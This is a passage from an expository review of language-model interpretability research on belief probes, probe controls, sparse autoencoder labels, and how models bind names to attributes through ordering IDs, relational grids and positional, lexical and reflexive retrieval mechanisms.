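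The second result is more informative than the first because a linear probe cannot compute Noor's belief from the two facts if they are encoded separately. Let $a$ be +1 if she sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't, and let $b$ be +1 for the almond statement and −1 for the oat statement. She believes the statement exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. Suppose the vector encoded only $a$ and $b$, in two separate directions. The probe's score would be $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, which would have to be positive in the two cases where she believes the statement and negative in the other two. The scores in the first two cases add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be positive. The scores in the other two also add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be negative. No probe can meet both conditions, so the network must already have combined the two facts in some way.

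Zhu and colleagues attribute the first label to an all-knowing "oracle" and treat it as the model's own belief, which is why their title includes the word "self". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also takes the probes as a sign that models represent a distinction between self and other. But the label only records whether a statement matches the story, so a probe can predict it without detecting any representation of a self.

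Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the method to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, probing the residual stream instead of single heads. The probes predicted the character's belief with about 80% accuracy for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Training a base model to follow instructions or chat raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Accuracy on truth was far higher, at 95% even for Pythia-70m. That is surprisingly high for such a small, weak model and may point to a shortcut. If statements about the changed situation tend to use different words from statements about the original one, a probe could predict truth from the statement alone. It couldn't predict the character's belief that way, because the same statement fits Noor's belief in one version and conflicts with it in the other.

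The belief results were also sensitive to wording. When Bortoletto and colleagues added a belief statement from an unrelated story, the probes became less accurate on the character's belief in every model, while their accuracy on truth stayed around 95%. Adding ten random tokens before the statement also generally lowered accuracy on belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that belief probes also work on models that process video. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads supported accurate predictions of the character's belief.

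Zhu and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering directions. Without steering, Mistral answered 33% of false-belief questions correctly. Steering along the direction for "the character believes this" gave 30%, and random directions gave 33%. A direction for "the character believes this and it is false", taken from a probe trained on all four cases at once, raised accuracy to 66%. So a direction that predicts the character's belief well can have almost no effect on the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal about the facts may have outweighed the belief signal.

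The survey concludes from the steering results that the represented beliefs probably have a causal role. The evidence for this is better in Mistral than in DeepSeek-7B, the other model steered. Steering with the combined direction raised the share of stories that Mistral answered correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief versions from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 63%, and the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have pushed DeepSeek toward the false-belief answer, whether or not the character had seen the change.

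Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains, raising the share with both versions right from 47% to 91% for Llama-2-13B-chat. However, they computed their steering vector from the average difference between contrasting completions of the same stories, without using a probe. Their result shows that steering can improve the answers, but not that the model normally uses the information their probes read.

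### Information that is present but idle

Evidence that probes find information a model doesn't need predates the work on beliefs. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties that play no part in the task they were trained on. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much a property matters to the model's behavior. They tested this with "amnesic probing", which removes a property from the vectors and checks whether the model's predictions change.

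A probe can be far more accurate than the model's own answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences and added the same vector to the residual stream at every token of one of them. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activation vector at the last token. They tracked both scores across published versions of the model from throughout its training. Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

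This comparison favors the probe, which learned from 288 labeled trials while the model saw no examples. Such an early model may not have understood the question. The gap also depends on where the researchers add the vector. For the scores above, they added it at the first layer. When they added it six layers later, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%. A wrong answer therefore shows only that the model didn't report the information under those conditions, not that it never can.

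A probe can also succeed at a position where the model doesn't make the relevant choice. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the color word always identified whether the color came from the belief clause or the reality clause. This isn't very surprising, since "believes" or "in reality" comes a few words earlier. But changing the part of the vector that controls which color the model names affected questions about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally. The model chose between belief and reality later, at the question.

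Some researchers therefore require more than accuracy before they call a representation a belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) uses four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein (2025). The representation must track the truth (accuracy), affect behavior (use), fit with the model's other beliefs (coherence) and work the same way across subjects (uniformity). In large models, the paper reports strong accuracy, reliable effects from steering and moderate coherence. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that were consistent across subjects. These results concern whether the model itself treats a statement as true, not whether it represents Noor as believing it. The same criteria could be applied to characters' beliefs, but probe accuracy would test only the first.

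### Untrained networks and the standard controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The scientists had left out the usual correction for testing many places at once, to show what happens without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has a similar problem. For example, a probe on BERT, an older language model, could predict better than chance whether sentences from movie reviews were positive or negative, even when BERT's weights were random instead of trained.

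The network had learned nothing about movies or opinions, but random weights still turn different words into different vectors, and attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into later ones. The probe is trained with the labels, so it can pick out whatever correlates with them. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that, before any training, OLMo's vectors let the probe find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. In a further test of three untrained networks, with a stronger disturbance and no question in the prompt, probes scored 31.5% just after the list and still 21.5% after another 256 tokens.

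Researchers have several controls against misleading successes of this kind:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trains the same probe on randomly reassigned labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Compression | Reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions before training the probe | The probe succeeds only because it has so many weights |
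| Text or position baseline | Trains a classifier on the words or their positions, without the model | Surface clues give away the label |
| Untrained network | Repeats the analysis on the same architecture with random weights | The architecture passes the information along without having learned to |
| Description length | Measures how much data or complexity the probe needs | The probe does most of the work |
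| Removal or change | Alters the information and observes the output | The model doesn't use the information |

Shuffling the labels is probably the best-known control, but an untrained network can pass it. Rubin and colleagues got 11.3% with shuffled labels and 37.2% with an untrained network, so the untrained network's result would look like a real finding if shuffled labels were the only comparison.

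*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) combines several of these controls. Its probes use vectors from Qwen3-32B to predict whether one step in an AI agent's work depends on an earlier step. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes on a version of the model with random weights scored 0.755, clearly above the shuffled-label control. But a classifier that used only five numbers about the positions of the two steps scored 0.792 without using the language model. The agents in these customer-service tasks nearly always look up the user, then the order, and then change the order, so position predicts much of the answer. Conditional probing measures what the vectors add to a simpler baseline. Here, adding the random network's vectors to the five numbers lowered the score by about 0.05.

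Description length addresses a different problem, that of a probe that computes the property itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits the method to Voita and Titov (2020). One version trains the probe on a few examples, tests it on the next batch, adds that batch to the training data and repeats. The total cost in bits is

$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i, \text{earlier examples})$$

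where $y_i$ is the correct label for vector $h_i$. Two probes may end up equally accurate, but the one that needed fewer examples to get there will have the lower total.

The belief probes pass some of these tests. Bortoletto and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to chance when the labels were shuffled, and that a few dimensions were usually enough to preserve most of the accuracy. This is good evidence that the Llama-2 probes weren't just fitting noise, though Pythia's accuracy was too low for the comparison to mean much. Testing probes on an untrained network would also be useful, because random nonlinear layers can combine two facts by accident, such as whether Noor saw the swap and what the statement says. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes models' social judgments, adds a baseline built from the words of each scenario. For one of its two datasets,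 it also tests the probes on types of scenario absent from their training.

Applying the multi-slot probe to an untrained Qwen3-32B would show how much information about earlier characters reaches later tokens without any learning. Existing results give some reason to think that training matters. Attention with random weights spreads fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so information about a character should fade slowly with distance, as information about the altered sentences did in Rubin and colleagues' untrained networks. In the trained Qwen3-32B, the probe's accuracy instead dropped sharply for characters before the previous one, though it stayed high for the first character.

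### How the previous character can mislead feature labels

To train a probe, researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that finds candidate properties without labels. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain the idea behind it. Networks seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, which they can do if only a few features are active at once. This is called superposition, and it is a different matter from the superposition catastrophe of colors and shapes. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder computes

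$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is usually much longer than the vector $h$. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, with its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$.

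These features come without names. The usual automatic labeling method collects the passages where a feature is most active and has a language model describe what they have in common around the active token. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that this works well for features about what the text is currently describing, but may mislabel features about the previous entity.

Suppose a feature means "the previous person is tall". It is active on "cool" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and on "funny" in "Dan is tall. Eve is funny." A labeler that looks mainly at the active words and the sentences containing them may label the feature "positive descriptions of people". In full-length descriptions like George's, the relevant words could be several sentences earlier. Even a labeler that notices "tall" may choose the label "tall person", and anyone who later sees the feature active on Bob's tokens would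 conclude that Bob is tall.

Bogdan and Lindsey raise this as a risk but didn't test how often it happens. The usual checks on labels might not catch it, because researchers often score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active, and a vague label like "positive descriptions of people" could score reasonably well. Shi and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Changing the text would be a more direct test. If a researcher replaces "tall" with "short" in Alice's sentence and leaves Bob's alone, a feature about Bob should hardly change on his tokens, while a feature about the person before him should switch off.

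## Interventions on simple facts: how a name is tied to its attribute

Patching and steering can show what a model relies on when it answers a question such as "Which city does Bob live in?" Researchers have used them most thoroughly on short texts that state one fact about each person or thing.

### Matching markers

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model usually links each name to its country through a binding ID. In the example with Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, "Alice" and "France" carry ID 1, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry ID 2. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches his.

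Two binding functions describe this. $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ gives the vectors stored at entity $e$ with marker $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ gives those stored at attribute $a$ with marker $k$. So the vectors at "Thailand" depend on Thailand and the marker $k=2$, but not on Bob. Two testable properties follow. *Factorizability* means that if the vectors at one country are replaced with those of another, the new country takes over the old one's partner and the other pair stays intact. *Position independence* means that the model matches markers regardless of where the tokens appear in the text.

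Feng and Steinhardt tested factorizability by patching LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. Suppose the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, while a separate source text says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. The experimenter replaces the vectors at "France", in every layer, with those at "Italy", and leaves the vectors at the other names and countries unchanged. In tests of this kind, the model favored the new city (here Rome) for Alice and kept the old one (Bangkok) for Bob. If the model had relied on Carol's name to link her to Italy in the source text, it should have had trouble linking Italy to Alice, whereas a marker 1 shared by Alice and Italy explains the link. When the vectors at "Alice" were also replaced with those at "Carol", the model answered "Rome" for Carol, and for Alice it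 spread its probability about evenly over the cities.

Feng and Steinhardt tested position independence using the way LLaMA encodes position. LLaMA rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its residual stream. They gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If position tied each name to its country, the answers should have reversed. Swapping the names had almost no effect. Swapping the countries had a small effect, because a country's score rose slightly when it moved later in the text, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias toward later tokens and correct for it by subtracting the typical score for each place in the list. Their accuracies below include this correction.

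### Shifting the markers

These swaps replace everything stored at a token. To change only the marker, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model simply adds it to the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ encodes the name or country and $b$ encodes the marker. If this is right, the same country in the second pair and in the first differs only by

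$$\Delta_A = \Gamma_A(a,2) - \Gamma_A(a,1) = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$$

They estimated $\Delta_A$ by averaging over 500 texts, so that the particular countries cancel out, and did the same with names for $\Delta_E$. Adding $\Delta_A$ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two countries' markers, so that the model answers that Alice is in Bangkok. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the original text.

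| Vectors shifted | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| Names | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

The last row is the best evidence that the shift does what the equations describe, because shifting the names and shifting the countries canceled each other out. If the added vectors had merely damaged the representations, shifting both should have done more harm than shifting one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher in every condition.

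The method can miss part of a mechanism. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) notes that its averaged differences assume the model encodes markers linearly, so they may understate a marker that the model encodes nonlinearly or spreads over several subspaces. In the two-person task, however, the fall from 99% to 0% suggests that the method missed little.

The model also used the new bindings in further reasoning. In a harder test on LLaMA-65B, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which color Elizabeth likes. The model has to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. It was right 73% to 79% of the time without an intervention, 24% to 28% when only the names or only the countries were shifted, and 71% to 77% when both were shifted.

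Markers can work even if they are vectors the model never produced for any text. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' markers, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added various combinations of marker vectors. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the new markers were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations well beyond the original markers. The model therefore seems to compare markers by distance in a continuous space, and it confuses pairs whose markers are too similar.

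The same space seems to serve many topics. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers in the capitals task with ones estimated from sentences on other topics. The model got 71% right with markers from sentences about colored shapes and 80% with markers from sentences about people's favorite foods, compared with 88% for markers from the capitals task itself. With three pairs, guessing is right 33% of the time. The interventions worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, got similar reversals in small networks they trained from scratch, provided the training data were varied enough.

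However, a multiple-choice task gave a different result. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on instructions, the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a movie review to classify. They copied in vectors from a text with the labels swapped, only at the last token of each option word and the whitespace after it. Both texts have the same tokens at these positions and list the options in the same order, so under the binding ID account the patch should have had no effect, but it almost completely switched the model's labels. Here the model apparently stores the label itself with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

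### Is the marker just order of appearance?

In all of these texts, marker 1 belongs to the first pair and marker 2 to the second, so the markers could be arbitrary tags or could simply mean "first" and "second". The test of position independence doesn't settle which, because it moves tokens after the model has computed their vectors, and those vectors could already encode the order of the pairs.

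Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked directly for a representation of the order of mention. They gave Llama-2-7B lists that place seven objects in seven lettered boxes, starting, for example, with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, followed by "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in this last phrase from 1,000 lists and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. In the middle layers, most clearly around layer 8, the vectors lined up along one direction according to the order in which the boxes were mentioned. Dai and colleagues call the information encoded along this direction an ordering ID.

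They then pushed the vector for Box Z, the first box, along this direction in equal steps. In one list, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. The answers were:

| Steps added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The third step returned "map" again, and the fourth skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or jump over one. Over many lists, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps matching its place. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

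Order of mention and token position usually rise together, so two tests separated them. The first added filler words before the list, such as "I will find out that", which moved every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order but had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. The second test inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first fact, so that an interjection took the second box's original position. One step along the direction still made the model return the second object.

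This direction doesn't encode whether the text relates the two things. When the text mentioned an apple and Box E separately, without putting one in the other, the order of the objects along the direction still correlated strongly with that of the boxes, only slightly less than in the original lists. An ordering ID can therefore help a model find the right object in a box that contains something, but the model needs other information to determine whether the text put anything there.

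The study also does not prove that ordering IDs and binding IDs are the same vectors. Feng and Steinhardt shifted vectors in the description, while Dai and colleagues shifted them in the question, and they did not directly observe how the two interact. Still, their result is consistent with other work on binding, where *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order, regardless of content, as a common finding.

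"Order" could still mean several things, including a name's place among the names and its fact's place among the facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separates these two. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the vector at the end of a question about Carol with the average vector for each place in the order. It was closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 96% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. So these models represent order by fact rather than by name, at least when they process a question.

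Zhou also averaged the change in this final vector between a question about one fact and a question about another. Adding this average to the vector for a question about a new list of four facts, with new names and foods, should redirect the model to a chosen fact. For example, if a list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding the average shift from the first fact to the second should change the answer about Petra to "amaranth". Such shifts produced the intended answer 84.1% of the time in Qwen, 53.9% in Gemma and 36.2% in Llama, while random vectors almost never did. Adding the exact change for the list being tested produced the intended answer more than 90% of the time in all three models. The part of the marker shared across lists therefore accounts for much of the effect in Qwen but far less in Llama.

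Some of the rest may be the identity of the item in the question. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined the queries and keys of attention heads that pick out the right box from nine in texts such as "the jam is in box Z". They averaged the products of queries and keys for boxes whose place matched that of the item in the question, and subtracted the average for boxes whose place didn't match. The difference shows the directions through which order attracts attention. They isolated the item's identity similarly, by comparing questions about different items. In Llama-3.1-8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of a head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

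If a key at "Z" helps attention find the box with the jam, it must contain something about jam. This goes beyond Feng and Steinhardt's account, in which only the attribute and the marker stored there affect the answer. Both results can hold because two well-separated markers are enough to tell two pairs apart, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that order alone becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

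So for short lists, the binding ID is probably in large part an ordering ID that gives each fact's position in the list, though models can also use the content of the pair.

### A grid for people with several attributes

One marker per person isn't enough when a text says several things about each. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui returned to the problem in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026). Their texts describe three entities, each with the same four relations. This example comes from their stories about cities:

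| | 1: born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Brad** | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| **2: Gary** | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| **3: James** | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

Dai and colleagues propose that each city carries two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, both assigned in order of introduction. If "Gary" and all his cities shared only marker 2, the model could not distinguish where he lives from where he was born. With two numbers, his cities Berlin and Chicago are in separate cells, (2, 2) and (2, 3).

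They generated 1,000 such texts in each of five domains (cities, countries, jobs, objects and personal relationships) and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as short stories. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the stories and saved the vectors at the attributes from a middle layer. They then predicted the two numbers from these vectors using partial least squares regression, which finds the directions in the vectors that vary most closely with given labels. With only a few directions, $R^2$ was nearly 1, which would be perfect prediction. It was about 0.95 in 13 further layouts, such as one where Brad has two attributes and Gary has three. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions.

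To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy. A direct question such as "Gary is now living in" repeats words from the story, which the model could simply match. Their format would instead be "given like Brad to Houston, Gary to". The proposed retrieval has four steps:

1. At "Houston", the model reads off relation number 2.
2. At "Gary", it reads off entity number 2.
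3. At the final "to", it combines them into the cell (2, 2).
4. It looks for the attribute in the story that has this pair of numbers, finds "Berlin" and gives it as the answer.

An experimenter can interfere with each of the first three steps. Steering the vector at "Houston" from relation 2 to relation 3 should change the answer to Chicago, the city Gary loves. Steering the vector at "Gary" from entity 2 to entity 3 should change it to Split, where James lives. Steering either number at the final token should also work. In both models, these interventions lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one. Because these are average changes in scores, they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how often the answer would change.

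Dai and colleagues also moved the vector at an attribute in the story, such as "Berlin", toward 10,000 points spread across the plane of the two main directions. The model's score for that attribute was highest within its own cell and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. In some domains a few cells were missing from the map, because two directions were too few to separate them. Larger disturbances along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbances along random directions had little effect. That control is fairly easy to pass, since random directions in a vector of 4,096 numbers seldom line up with anything the model uses. Switching off attention heads gives more specific evidence. Dai and colleagues ranked the heads by how much cell information they carried to the final token, and removing the top ones reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads.

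The relation number might only record an attribute's place within each person's description. To test this, they changed the order of the relations for the second and third entities but kept the original numbers. A regression trained on the reordered stories still predicted the numbers in the original ones with an $R^2$ of around 0.8. Attributes also had similar vectors along the grid's directions when their relations were similar in meaning, such as "works as" and "serves as". The relation axis therefore seems to mix order with meaning, unlike a pure ordering ID.

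The evidence that all five domains share one grid is weaker. A regression trained on one domain often predicted the numbers poorly in another. Dai and colleagues improved these predictions by first adding a correction vector, the average difference between the two domains. But they computed a separate correction for each cell, so choosing the right one requires knowing the answer. In some cases, the correction vector alone predicted the cell better than the model's own vector did. The improvement is therefore poor evidence of a shared grid.

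The grid can also recover a binding that the model's answer gets wrong. One set of texts says, for example, that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, that the person in Singapore is male and that the person in Canada is female. When the pairings went against stereotype, as they do here, Tulu-2-13B gave the right gender only about 56% of the time when asked. A regression on the vector at the gender word identified the right person 94% of the time. When the pairings were stereotypical, the model's answers were right about 100% of the time and the regression about 95%. The model had evidently linked "female" to the CEO in many texts where its answer followed the stereotype.

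### From templates to ordinary text

The largest of these tests use either nine pairs or three entities with four relations each. Nearly all the names and attributes are single tokens, nothing moves from one entity to another, and the text states every answer outright. In these tests, order of mention identifies each fact almost perfectly. In ordinary writing, a person's attributes are scattered over many pages, often next to a pronoun instead of a name, and writers don't introduce every character with the same four relations.

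Some of the effects weaken when the text is made slightly more like ordinary prose. When Zhou placed the four facts in short paragraphs, with varied verbs and unrelated sentences in between, the success rate of the shifts fell from 84.1% to 44.5% in Qwen, from 53.9% to 42.4% in Gemma and from 36.2% to 14.0% in Llama. Dai and colleagues tried to predict the entity and relation numbers in real documents annotated with facts about people, places and organizations. The predictions were better for documents that resembled the ones used to train the regression. They did not try to steer the model's answers on these documents, so the evidence that models retrieve facts through the grid comes entirely from synthetic texts.

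## Interventions on long lists: three ways a model finds the answer

Most of the interventions so far used lists of two to nine facts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger extended the lists to 20 facts and found that, with lists this long, models use order of mention as only one of three signals to find an answer.

One example lists what four people love: ale for Ann, jam for Joe, pie for Pete and tea for Tim. Each clause contains a group of entities, such as Tim and tea. The question "What does Tim love?" gives one member of a group as a cue ("Tim"), and the model has to find another member as the answer ("tea").

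### Place, cue and pointer

Just before the model retrieves the answer, the vector at the last token of the prompt has to contain something that picks the answer out. It could be any of three things:

- **The group's place in the list.** The vector encodes "fourth", and the model retrieves the answer from the fourth group. This is the *positional mechanism*, and an ordering ID could supply the place.
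- **The cue.** The vector encodes "Tim", and the model retrieves whatever the text binds to Tim. This is the *lexical mechanism*.
- **A pointer to the answer.** The vector encodes an address that came from the token "tea" in the list and leads back to that token. This is the *reflexive mechanism*.

All three lead to "tea", so the model's ordinary answer can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching only the vector at the last token. Their source text has the same names and the same foods and drinks in a different arrangement: Joe now comes first and loves ale, Ann is second and loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim still loves tea. The question is what Ann loves. The answer to the original question then depends on what the copied vector contains:

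| What the vector brings from the source text | Where it leads in the original list | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place "second" (positional) | Joe loves jam | jam |
| The cue "Ann" (lexical) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim loves tea | tea |

The pointer seems redundant until the question runs the other way, as in "Who loves tea?" To find "Tim" with the lexical mechanism, the model would need a trace of "tea" stored at "Tim". But tokens can attend only to earlier ones, and "tea" comes after "Tim" in the list. The model can get around this by carrying an address forward:

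1. At "tea" in the list, attention brings in an address for "Tim".
2. At "tea" in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and copies the address.
3. At the last token, attention copies the address from the question and uses it to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came before the cue, they stopped the cue in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token right after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the cue, they blocked attention from the cue in the question to all the entities in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. This fits the lexical mechanism, which needs only the cue word, already present in the question.

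### What happens with 20 groups

The experiments cover nine open-weight models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters; Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion; and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. All nine did a task about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more, on topics such as chemistry experiments and sports. In every task except the box task, each group has three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and any of them can be the answer.

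With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer when the copied place was at the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first member of its group, the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last, and both contributed when it was in between.

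Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the copied place. If the vector encoded "tenth", for example, the model might give the answer from the ninth or twelfth group. So the model seems to represent places in the middle of the list imprecisely. Similarly, probes could easily tell the first and last groups apart by place, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups.

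A list of 20 groups is also a longer text than a list of three. To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of length, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The padding changed the results little, so the number of groups matters more here than the number of tokens.

The models still do this task well despite the blurring. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger on their work, reports that accuracy stayed above 98% as the number of groups grew. In an unpatched run, the three signals agree. When the researchers patched a run so that the positional signal and one of the others led to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's answer. The 20% figure therefore measures how often the model follows the positional signal when the experimenters make the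 signals conflict, and doesn't directly measure how often a model is wrong.

The same pattern appeared in all nine models and in the two models tested with varied phrasing. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models.

### A pointer or the answer itself?

A patched model may answer "pie" because it had already retrieved "pie" in the source run and the patch copied that answer. This explanation is simpler than one in which the patch copies a pointer.

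To rule out the possibility that the patch copies the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the original list. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to match in the original list. When they patched at the usual layer, Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod".

Repeating the patch one layer later, after the model has retrieved the answer, did make it output "cod". A general mechanism that suppresses words absent from the text would have blocked "cod" there too, so it doesn't explain the earlier result. The two results together are strong evidence that the vector contains a pointer at the earlier layer and the answer at the later one.

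The same method can disable the lexical mechanism. If the source question asks about Max, who isn't in the original list, the lexical cue matches nothing there. With either signal disabled, the model fell back on the positional mechanism and often gave an answer from a nearby group.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for how the three signals combine. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the places in the original list to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals lead. In the example with Ann, they are 2, 1 and 3. With $n$ groups, the score for the answer from group $i$ is

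$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on $i_P$. It gives neighboring groups part of the score, and its width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list. The other two terms each add a bonus to a single group, since $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, "jam" is at the peak of the curve, "ale" and "pie" each get a bonus plus some score from the curve, and "tea" gets only some score from the curve.

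To fit the weights, they ran 150 patches for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 combinations of places and averaged the model's probabilities within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the resulting 8,000 distributions and used the rest for validation and testing. They measured fit as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1 and distributions that don't overlap score 0. The table gives this score for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

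| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | .95 | .96 | .94 |
| All three, with place as a single point | .86 | .85 | .85 |
| Without the lexical term | .94 | .91 | .75 |
| Without the reflexive term | .69 | .87 | .92 |
| Without the positional term | .67 | .68 | .67 |
| Place alone, as a bell curve | .69 | .84 | .74 |
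| Place alone, as a single point | .42 | .46 | .45 |
| Equal probability for every group | .44 | .57 | .49 |

The full formula has an average similarity of .95 to the model's output, compared with .44 for the older view that the model looks up one exact place and .50 for a uniform guess. The older view can score lower than a uniform guess because similarity falls when a formula is too certain. For example, if a formula puts all its probability on one group and the model gives that group only 20%, the similarity is about .39.

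The comparison between .95 and .44 exaggerates what the two added mechanisms contribute. Replacing the single point with a bell curve alone raises the average to about .76. The lexical and reflexive terms account for the rest, and the table shows that each matters most where the reading order would lead us to expect.

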